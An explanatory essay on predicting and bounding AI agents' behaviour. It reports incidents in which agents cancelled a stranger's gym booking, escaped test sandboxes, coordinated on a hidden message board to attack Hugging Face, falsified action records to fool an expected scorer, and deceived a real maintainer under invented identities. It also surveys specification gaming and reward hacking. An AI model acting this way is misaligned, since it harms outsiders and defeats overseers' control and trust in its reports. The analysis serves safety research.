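# Can the behaviour of AI agents be anticipated and bounded in advance?

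## What does it mean to anticipate or to bound an agent's behaviour?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser or an email account, that takes many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. People use agents to write software, manage their email and book restaurants. Agents sometimes pursue a goal in ways that neither their developers nor their users wanted. The news agency Anadolu reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that agents under test had escaped a test environment or entered another company's systems. Such cases raise the question of how much people can know about an agent's behaviour, and how firmly they can limit it, before they set the agent running.

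An agent differs from a chatbot in that it acts. In an example from The New Indian Express, a chatbot offers information or suggestions about a railway journey, while an agent with the necessary permissions can complete the booking. An agent also differs from a conventional program, in which a programmer decides each step beforehand. If the train is full, a booking script stops because nobody wrote a further step, but an agent can look at the result, choose another route and try again. It can do this unattended, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Anadolu that the user can take a shower or go to sleep while the agent works.

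Training doesn't specify the agent's steps either. Developers first train a language model to predict text. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the procedure adjusts the model to make whatever led to a high score more likely. The score often depends on the result, such as whether software passes its tests. Rewarding a result leaves open how to reach it, so the model can find approaches that nobody could have written down. But training strengthens any approach that earns the score, including one that the developer would have ruled out had it come to mind. Developers can also penalise bad methods, but only those that the grader detects. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) surveys incidents in which "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means".

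### The Pilates booking

In April 2026 Andrew Bird, who runs an AI company, had an agent book him into popular gym classes. He used OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model carry out tasks on a user's behalf, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Bird wrote in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that the agent discovered the booking software's interface for other programs was missing authorisation checks. The agent could book classes months before the gym meant to open them and cancel other members' reservations.

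Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026) relays a fuller account that ABC News, the Australian broadcaster, gave on 10 August. Bird was fourth on the waiting list for a class and asked the agent whether it could improve his position. The agent cancelled the entry of the person in first place, then told Bird he had moved up to third. When he asked it to undo the change, it replied that it could not, and that the person it had removed would have to rejoin at the back of the queue.

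There is less evidence for this than the amount of coverage suggests. Bird's post states only that the agent could cancel other people's reservations. The claim that it did so comes from the ABC report and the messages quoted there. Most later accounts repeat ABC's, including the notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber-security and signals-intelligence agency, which cites the broadcaster for the facts (ASD, 2026). Bird has since deleted his post without explanation and declined an interview with the BBC, according to SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of the BBC's story. Anthropic declined to comment and the software company would not discuss security matters, according to Entrepreneur's *A Man Asked His AI Assistant to Book a Gym Class*. Nobody has identified the stranger. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* is based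 on two reports, Bird's and ABC's, and includes the word "reportedly" in its title.

Bird also sells AI products, and Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* found considerable public scepticism for that reason. The claim that the cancellation went through comes from the agent itself, a further weakness that has drawn less attention. Agents do not always report accurately. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, a study summarised by The New Indian Express, tested 11 language models on 200 tasks and found that agents sometimes guessed at results or simulated actions when a tool was unavailable.

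Thickstun suspects AI companies of hyping such episodes in their own systems. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, told Anadolu that it has become harder to explain them as marketing now that other evaluations, including those by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), have found similar behaviour. Those findings make the Pilates story plausible but don't confirm it, since it rests on a single witness's account.

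### Unintended behaviour, misuse and error

If the account is right, the cancellation was unintended behaviour, meaning conduct that serves the specification as the agent pursues it but that the developer or user did not want. The specification is the stated goal, instructions, rules or scoring used to direct or train an agent. ASD classifies the case as specification gaming, its term for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention.

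Misuse is different because the person wants the harm. In 2025 Anthropic identified an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The New Indian Express reports that the attackers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and that the company estimated AI handled 80–90% of the tactical operations. The agent served its operators' purpose. Vetting customers might prevent some misuse, but it would not have prevented the gym booking incident, in which the user wanted to go to Pilates. Australian criminal law makes a similar distinction. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* considers three offences, all of which require proof that a person knew the access or the change was unauthorised.

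The line is less clear than it looks, however. By the time Bird asked about the waiting list, the agent had already told him that it had got round the limit on early bookings. He knew it was liable to do that sort of thing, and he asked for more. He says he did not intend to take anyone's place, and nothing contradicts him. But a user who repeats a request after seeing one such shortcut has more reason to expect another than a user who has seen none.

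A simple error is a failure that does not serve the goal, such as booking Tuesday instead of Thursday. The cancellation did serve the goal, since Bird moved up. But in its apology, the agent described something closer to a simple error. It said it had been testing whether cancellation worked and should have used "a dry-run approach rather than a live call". The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* notes that the agent expressed regret for the method, not the act. The model generated this apology after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Simple errors should become rarer as models improve, but unintended shortcuts may not, since a more capable agent can find more of them.

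### Getting it right beforehand

The worry that people must settle a machine's purpose before they start it is much older than AI agents. The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that the purpose people put into a machine can differ from what they really want. One of his examples, reproduced in a LessWrong forum post titled *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, is a machine that learns to win war games. If the rules for victory do not match what a country wants, the machine may secure "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. Wiener also uses the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and has nearly drowned by the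 time his master returns.

In these stories, the machine and the broom work properly. The fault is in the instruction, and people discover it only once the machine or broom is running. The subtitle of Wiener's article adds that learning machines' "unforeseen strategies" may appear "at rates that baffle their programmers". A person who cannot follow what a machine is doing cannot count on correcting it midway. In a 1964 passage quoted by the literary website The Marginalian (2019), Wiener wrote of a machine "of which we must ask the right questions in advance".

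The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the "control problem" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The problem is how people could control what a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would do. According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he divides the possible answers into two kinds. Capability control limits what the system can do. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that suit human interests, which continues Wiener's concern with purpose. Bostrom holds that any method of either kind has to be in place before the system reaches superintelligence, because afterwards it could have a decisive advantage over humans and control might no longer be possible.

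That argument depends on there being no second chance. The need to be right beforehand therefore applies, on a small scale, to any action that nobody can undo, even if the agent is not superintelligent. Thickstun points out that the science-fiction scenario of runaway intelligence has not come to pass, and Bird's agent had no decisive advantage over anyone, but the stranger still permanently lost their place on the waiting list. Where people can reverse an action, as the gym could presumably have cancelled the early bookings, correcting it afterwards may be good enough.

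### Four tasks that go by one name

It is less obvious what "right beforehand" requires. The New Indian Express asks whether humans can predict what autonomous systems will do beyond their assigned scope, meaning the actions and systems someone has authorised for the task. In sentences like this, "predict" can refer to at least four tasks, some harder than others.

Let *A* be the set of all sequences of actions an agent could carry out from a given starting point, and let *F* be the subset of *A* that its developer or user would not want.

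- **Predicting** means saying which member of *A* will occur, or at least which action comes next.
- **Enumerating** means listing the members of *F* in advance, either one by one or by kind.
- **Estimating** means giving the probability that whatever occurs will fall in *F*.
- **Bounding** means showing that every member of *A* stays within some limit, for example that none of them cancels a stranger's booking. A guaranteed ceiling on the probability of failure, or on the damage, is also a bound. A measured failure rate is not, because the next thousand runs may go differently.

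To predict the cancellation, someone would have needed to know both the model and the gym's software. Bird did not know that the checks were missing. The agent found out by trying, so a forecast would have needed facts that only the run revealed. Niusha Shafiabady of Australian Catholic University told Information Age that the AI had found the vulnerability, not created it. Models also usually select their output with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different actions on another day. Anyone familiar with agents could still have made the less specific prediction that this one might keep looking for a way into a full class.

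Enumeration did rather better, at least for kinds of behaviour. ASD had already warned in guidance that agents may exploit loopholes to meet an objective, and Schneier (2026) wrote in *AI Genie in the Wild* that he had used this sort of example as a hypothetical in his talks before it happened. But almost certainly nobody had listed the specific case of an agent removing the first person in a queue to test whether removal works, and Bird could not have worked out where to look from the category alone. It is also unclear what he should have told the agent. If he had told it to use no loopholes, it would still have had to judge whether an early booking that the software accepts is a loophole.

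We can estimate how often agents will misbehave without forecasting what each one will do or listing everything it might do. The New Indian Express reports that in July 2026 AISI ran one cyber-security challenge 122 times across seven models, and that in 10 of those runs, about 8%, agents took actions on the live internet beyond the scope of the test. That rate applies only to that challenge and that mix of models. It cannot be used for gym bookings, where there is one reported failure and no count of the attempts. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour", but he gave no rate. Even an accurate rate would not measure severity. AISI says its ten runs caused no real-world harm, but a much rarer failure could cause a great deal.

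Bounding the agent's behaviour would have been the easiest way to change the outcome of the Pilates case. The booking software did not check whether a cancellation came from the member who held the place, IBTimes UK explains. If it had checked properly, the stranger would have stayed in the queue however many cancellation requests the agent sent. A programmer could have added that check without knowing that AI agents existed. Bird could also have limited the agent by letting it read the timetable and propose a booking, but approving any change himself. ASD recommends this kind of human review. Alex Goller, of the security company Illumio, told Cyber Daily that the general approach should be to define exactly what an agent may do, and not to rely only on instructions about what it should not do.

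Limits of this sort make an agent less useful. If it must ask before every change, its user cannot leave it to work overnight. Bird wrote of the permissions he had granted that "the same generosity that made it useful gave it room to overachieve", and he still thought them worth granting.

It is therefore a mistake, and a common one, to conclude that nobody can control an agent because nobody can predict what it will do. The opposite mistake is to assume that a limit is enforced without checking. The gym's website displayed a rule about how far ahead members could book, but the underlying system did not enforce it. A bound is a claim about the system as built, and it restricts only some actions. For example, a check on who was cancelling would have protected the stranger but still let the agent book months in advance.

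## What have agents done that their developers did not foresee?

The Pilates story depends on one man's account of what an agent told him. The evidence is better for a series of incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, because they happened during security tests and the testers recorded what the agents did. In each incident, agents taking part in a test acted against people or companies outside the test.

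Developers can fail to foresee the kind of behaviour an agent shows, its route or its scale. If the kind of behaviour is cheating on a test, the route is the steps the agent takes and the weaknesses it exploits, and the scale is how many agents cheat, how long they keep going and how much they affect. Developers have no reason to guard against a kind of behaviour they never thought of, but if they expected it by another route or on a smaller scale, it makes sense to ask why their precautions were not enough.

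### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark that tests whether an AI model can exploit security flaws in software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it broke in. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym. It switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to know the most its models could do. To contain the agents, it relied on a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI designed the sandbox to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but let them fetch software packages from a shared internal service.

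Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. ExploitGym estimates that the intended flaw offers no way into 30–40% of its target programs. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that it could leave messages for other agents on the package service and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,100 messages.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest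 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Something like a management structure soon developed on the board. One agent with a large computing budget directed projects that involved hundreds of others, and many of the agents it assigned work to delegated parts of that work. Agents set up conventions for reserving shared equipment and vetoing one another's experiments. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. They did not always coordinate well. Several formed confident theories about why their machines kept resetting, and one persuaded others to hurry by predicting a wave of resets, which did not come at the predicted time.

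On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Users had left them exposed on the internet. The next morning the same agent found a weakness in the company's systems. After the news reached the board, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join the effort, and about 700 took part in all. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran their own code on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

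OpenAI did not stop the attack, because it did not know about it. Early on 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It announced the intrusion three days later, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI learned about a week after the attack that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

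An alert about its own systems led OpenAI there. Agents had also broken into part of the company's cloud infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What the agents were after

The first explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, was that the agents had been looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's August report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

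Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning more about an automated scorer they expected to check their work. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had inferred from the benchmark's published paper that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. They then spent most of their effort trying to fool it. They tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, falsify the records of their actions and find out how the scorer worked.

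As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had not set up the scorer that the agents were trying to fool, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out. This makes the attack much harder to predict than ordinary cheating. Someone who knew the real set-up and assumed that the agents would take the easiest way to a high score would have predicted some quiet cheating, but no attack on another company. To predict the attack, they would have needed to know what the agents would wrongly infer from a research paper.

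The investigators used AI agents to classify the stated reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, but 89 also showed interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%, so the earlier explanation was incomplete but had some basis. The investigators found the two motives hard to separate and did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

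There is better evidence that the agents recognised the attack as outside their scope. Their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. Many noted in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, that Hugging Face was not part of the task. One acknowledged this but continued, reasoning that its task was impossible and its "peers" were doing the same. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of the exercise, though they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

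A few agents held back. One declined to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept exploring them. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so.

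OpenAI's later experiments suggest that instructions do make a difference, even though the agents had known the rule and broken it. When OpenAI ran the models with the software and standing instructions that it uses in its products, attempts to compromise outside infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But these results are preliminary, and OpenAI designed the experiments after the incident to measure the behaviour it had just seen, so they do not show how well the same instructions would work against a different shortcut. Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents in July, so outsiders cannot compare it with the standing instructions.

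The inquiry by Wijk and colleagues had considerable limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and could examine only the period it set, 26 June to 13 July. The seven questions they had agreed on did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. They could not run the research model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they flag.

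A more serious difficulty was that nobody could read all the material in six days. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues cannot rule out that some of these readers lied. About 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the original agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious trials. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board, so it is more reliable than any claim about what the agents wanted.

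### Two months of early signs

The behaviour began before July. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that relied on online documents it could not open. The agent tried to break into the package service to reach the internet. It failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May another agent needed a file it could not reach, so it used the same service to leave a note asking any other agent to upload the file. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and writing their own.

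OpenAI had several chances to notice where this was going:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the wider network. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop the test.
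- On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

OpenAI took the service offline, started a fresh copy, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had set up a new message board by a different method and were reaching the internet again. OpenAI says its incident responders had not understood how important the message board was. They closed one route, but the agents still had impossible tasks, plenty of time and a shared service to explore.

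OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded this sort of behaviour. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the website had no function for setting one. The agent took control of the underlying machine to change the time, and training rewarded that too. Over one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often and became more likely to share data with one another through improvised channels.

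Agents were far more likely to discuss a task on the board if it was impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed there. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to end up on the board. Even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, a developer could learn from these patterns that a long run on an impossible task was risky.

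OpenAI calls the incident a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That description is hard to reconcile with the company's own chronology, in which the same elements had already come together in May. A better defence is that the company found the patterns in training by searching millions of runs after it knew what to look for. That defence does not cover the alerts in June and July, which staff saw at the time. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

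### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began to search its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a version of its Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

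These agents had the task of attacking a fictional company and finding a hidden piece of data, and were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were in fact online, so the agents did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the machines were online.

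In the first incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and broke into it, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

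In the second incident, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public registry, believing that the fictional company would install it. Early in the run, it had noted that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that the internet was not real, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. It needed an email address to open a registry account. Some email services required a phone number, and at one point the agent tried to obtain money to pay for one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the agent collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

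In the third incident, an unreleased research model could not find its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the application was real and unrelated to the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, the task of getting a model to act as people intend. That is fair for the third incident, in which the agent had false information about where it was and stopped once it discovered the error. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed.

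These cases are also difficult to turn into a failure rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but Anthropic does not say how many of the other runs had an open connection. If only a small share did, the rate among runs with an open connection would be much higher.

More hopefully, the company observes that only the newest of the three models stopped. It admits that it cannot establish a trend from three incidents with different tasks.

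### Real people as targets

In the same week, the UK's AISI was running the tests described in its *Incident Report*. Agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, and AISI deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. No agent escaped from the sandbox, but some used the connection to act against outsiders.

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs in these tests, but the rate differed greatly between models. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were also not independent of one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it had left. One agent's misconduct therefore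 made misconduct by others more likely, an effect the percentages do not show.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, whose code is public and open to contributions. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under another name. It also sent harmful files to real people. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but says that in several cases the outcome depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

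AISI had expected agents to explore routes that their operators did not intend. It had recently reported that every leading model it tested for cheating did cheat, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. But AISI did not anticipate that an agent would use the open connection to target real people, and it had never before seen a model attempt social engineering against them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute described the episode as its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

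It is unclear how much of this the set-up explains. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge appear impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also behaved this way in others where they had everything they needed. AISI says that nobody had specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering, because such an instruction had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. But according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, OpenAI said that its model's two actions used the internet in ways the test prompt prohibited.

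AISI also does not know when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world. Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An agent that deceives someone it believes is a character in an exercise makes a different mistake from one that knowingly deceives a real person, even if the harm to that person is the same.

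The behaviour at AISI took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI had announced that its agents had attacked another company during a test. Anthropic had stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but only general network monitoring detected it, because AISI was not monitoring the test itself. The institute accepts that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider.

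### Looking for failures without a list

Several of these behaviours had precedents in *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents in a live laboratory environment. The agents had email accounts, files, a memory that lasted between conversations, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on a computer. The researchers made ordinary requests and also tried to make the agents misbehave. This is a form of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

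The study documents eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they were using. They used computing resources without limit, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In one type of failure, an outsider gained partial control of a system. In several cases an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed that it had not, which is another reason to be careful with the gym agent's account of itself.

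The researchers called their study exploratory, which suited their interest in failures that emerge when a language model gains autonomy, tools and contact with several parties at once. A checklist covers only failures that someone has already thought of, usually one at a time. A person who is free to improvise can follow up an odd response and try unplanned combinations. However, the eleven selected cases show what can happen but not how often, and another twenty researchers might have found different cases.

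*Agents of Chaos* documented the spread of unsafe practices between agents five months before the attack on Hugging Face. But its cases came from people, some with hostile intent, interacting with agents. In July, OpenAI's agents learned the shortcuts from one another without anyone trying to make them misbehave.

### Kind, route or scale

The table sets out what the testers assumed in each of the main incidents and whether they had grounds to expect something else.

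| Incident | What the testers assumed | What happened | Was this kind of behaviour on record? | Would a known safeguard have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | The sandbox would keep agents offline and apart | About 1,200 agents communicated and about 700 attacked another company | Yes. OpenAI staff had seen the message board and forbidden internet access in May | Probably. In a later trial, a review system from OpenAI's products flagged most of the dangerous actions |
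| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | The test machines were offline | Four runs broke into a real company | Yes. Breaking in was the task | Yes. A check of the connection would have revealed the error |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | The test machines were offline | A malicious package ran on 15 real systems | Largely. An attack was the task, but the agent went to unexpected lengths | Yes, the same check |
| Anthropic, research model | The test machines were offline | The agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | Yes. Breaking in was the task | Yes, the same check |
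| AISI | Agents would use the internet to download tools | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some aimed at real people | Cheating was. AISI had not seen a model target real people in this way | Largely. AISI already restricted internet access in its other tests |

OpenAI knew that models cheat and had seen its agents leave the sandbox and exchange messages, but it did not foresee the route of the July attack or, above all, its scale. The agents used software flaws that OpenAI did not know about, some of which nobody had discovered before. OpenAI also did not expect hundreds of agents with separate tasks to divide up the work and risk their own results for the group. Even so, the attack was a much larger version of something OpenAI had already seen. The agents had been asking one another for help since May, and the research model's training had encouraged collaboration. There is some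 case for calling the attack a new kind of behaviour, because OpenAI describes it as the first known case of a group of agents mounting an unauthorised attack.

The route was the only thing Anthropic did not foresee, and it had little to do with the agents. The models followed the exercise's instructions, and the mistake was about the network. Someone could have found it before the first run by trying to open a web page from the test machine, without predicting how an agent might behave. How far Mythos 5 went is a partial exception.

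AISI's case comes closest to an unforeseen kind of behaviour, but the institute says that deception in pursuit of a goal had been "largely theoretical" until recently, so people had thought of it. They had not seen an agent deceive a stranger during a routine test, so AISI had not set up the test to prevent it.

The last column of the table is easier to fill in now than it would have been in June. A known safeguard helps only if someone decides that a test needs it, and staff had a reason for leaving safeguards off in these tests. Filters that block cyber attacks would have prevented OpenAI from measuring how well its models could carry one out. But watching a test while it runs need not change the result, and neither Anthropic nor AISI was doing that.

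How much counts as foreseen also depends on how broadly someone describes the behaviour. Any of the testers would have agreed beforehand that an agent may break rules to reach its goal, and that description covers every case in the table. But nobody would have written down in advance that agents may attack a company that hosts datasets to learn about a scorer that does not exist.

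## Why can the ways an agent might go wrong not be listed in full?

Suppose an agent can choose among 20 actions at each of 30 steps. It has 20^30 possible sequences of actions, or about 10^39. A computer that checked a billion sequences a second would need about 10^30 seconds to check them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Many real agents have even more options because they can write and run their own programs, which means there is no fixed list of actions they can take.

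However, the size of the number proves little. Chess has far more possible games than that, yet its rules fit on a few pages, and a programmer can state exactly which final positions count as a win. A short rule can cover a very large set. If one of the agent's 20 actions is cancelling a stranger's booking, about 79% of the sequences include it, and a single prohibition rules them all out.

Describing all of a booking agent's unwanted sequences of actions beforehand is hard, regardless of how many there are, because whether an action is acceptable depends on people's wishes and permissions, which do not appear in a list of actions. For example, cancelling another member's booking is fine if that member is the user's wife and she asked for it, and booking months ahead is fine if the gym allows it.

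### Meeting the letter of the goal

Specification gaming, the kind of shortcut that ASD saw in the gym booking, is older than today's agents. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drew on about 60 examples from AI research. In one, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game earned rewards for hitting green blocks along the course, so it circled and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes the boat's problem mathematically, with an example in which even a small reward for a step on the way to a goal makes an agent stay at that step.

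Each of these failures is easy to prevent once someone has seen it. The Lego reward could also require the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it is easy to leave out such a condition. The designer has no complete list to check against, and some conditions never occur to them. A simulated robot meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because its designer had relied on the simulated physics. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that a traffic-control system might similarly exploit security flaws that its designers had assumed did not exist. Andrew Bird made the same kind of assumption about his gym's software.

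*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides such cases into two overlapping categories, those where the reward was wrong, as in the Lego case, and those where the environment had a gap, as with the sliding robot. The remedy is to change the reward or close the gap. The boundary between the categories is "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environments together define a task.

Developers cannot forbid unexpected methods either, because that would exclude good solutions as well as bad ones. In 2016 the program AlphaGo astonished experts with a pivotal move, now known as Move 37, against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Krakovna and colleagues place the move on the same spectrum as the flipped block and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart.

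More precise specifications have not solved the problem. Programming tasks often come with automated tests, which are about as explicit as a specification gets. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) looked for wrong solutions that pass such tests and found them for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, a well-known collection. They were much rarer in two other collections (9 of 112 tasks and 2 of 62), so careful test-writing helps. But these figures come from one-shot attacks, and further attempts might find more.

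Current models take such shortcuts. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings.

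Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after reinforcement learning that trained them to reason. The training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. Telling models not to exploit particular features of a setting reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero. Most of these models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. A more basic limitation is that the researchers could measure only the shortcuts they had thought of.

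Good behaviour on one test also does not reliably predict good behaviour on another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploitation rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. But *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games with planted flaws, found that a model's tendency to cheat in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another.

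### Forbidding one route at a time

Forbidding each failure as it turns up is unlikely to make up for being unable to list them all in advance, according to the "nearest unblocked strategy" argument associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a system chooses whatever best serves its goal and someone forbids that choice, the system moves to the next best, which may be very similar. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness and which plans to give people heroin. When its programmers forbid heroin, it turns to cocaine, then to drugs that are not on any list, then to paying humans to administer them.

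The same thing could happen with a simple booking agent. If its goal is to get the user into a full class on Tuesday, it might begin by cancelling another member's place.

1. The developer forbids it to cancel other members' bookings. It moves one of them to Thursday.
2. The developer forbids it to change other members' bookings in any way. It writes to a member to say that the class is off, and the member cancels.
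3. The developer forbids it to contact other members. It tells the gym's front desk that one of them is ill and won't be coming.
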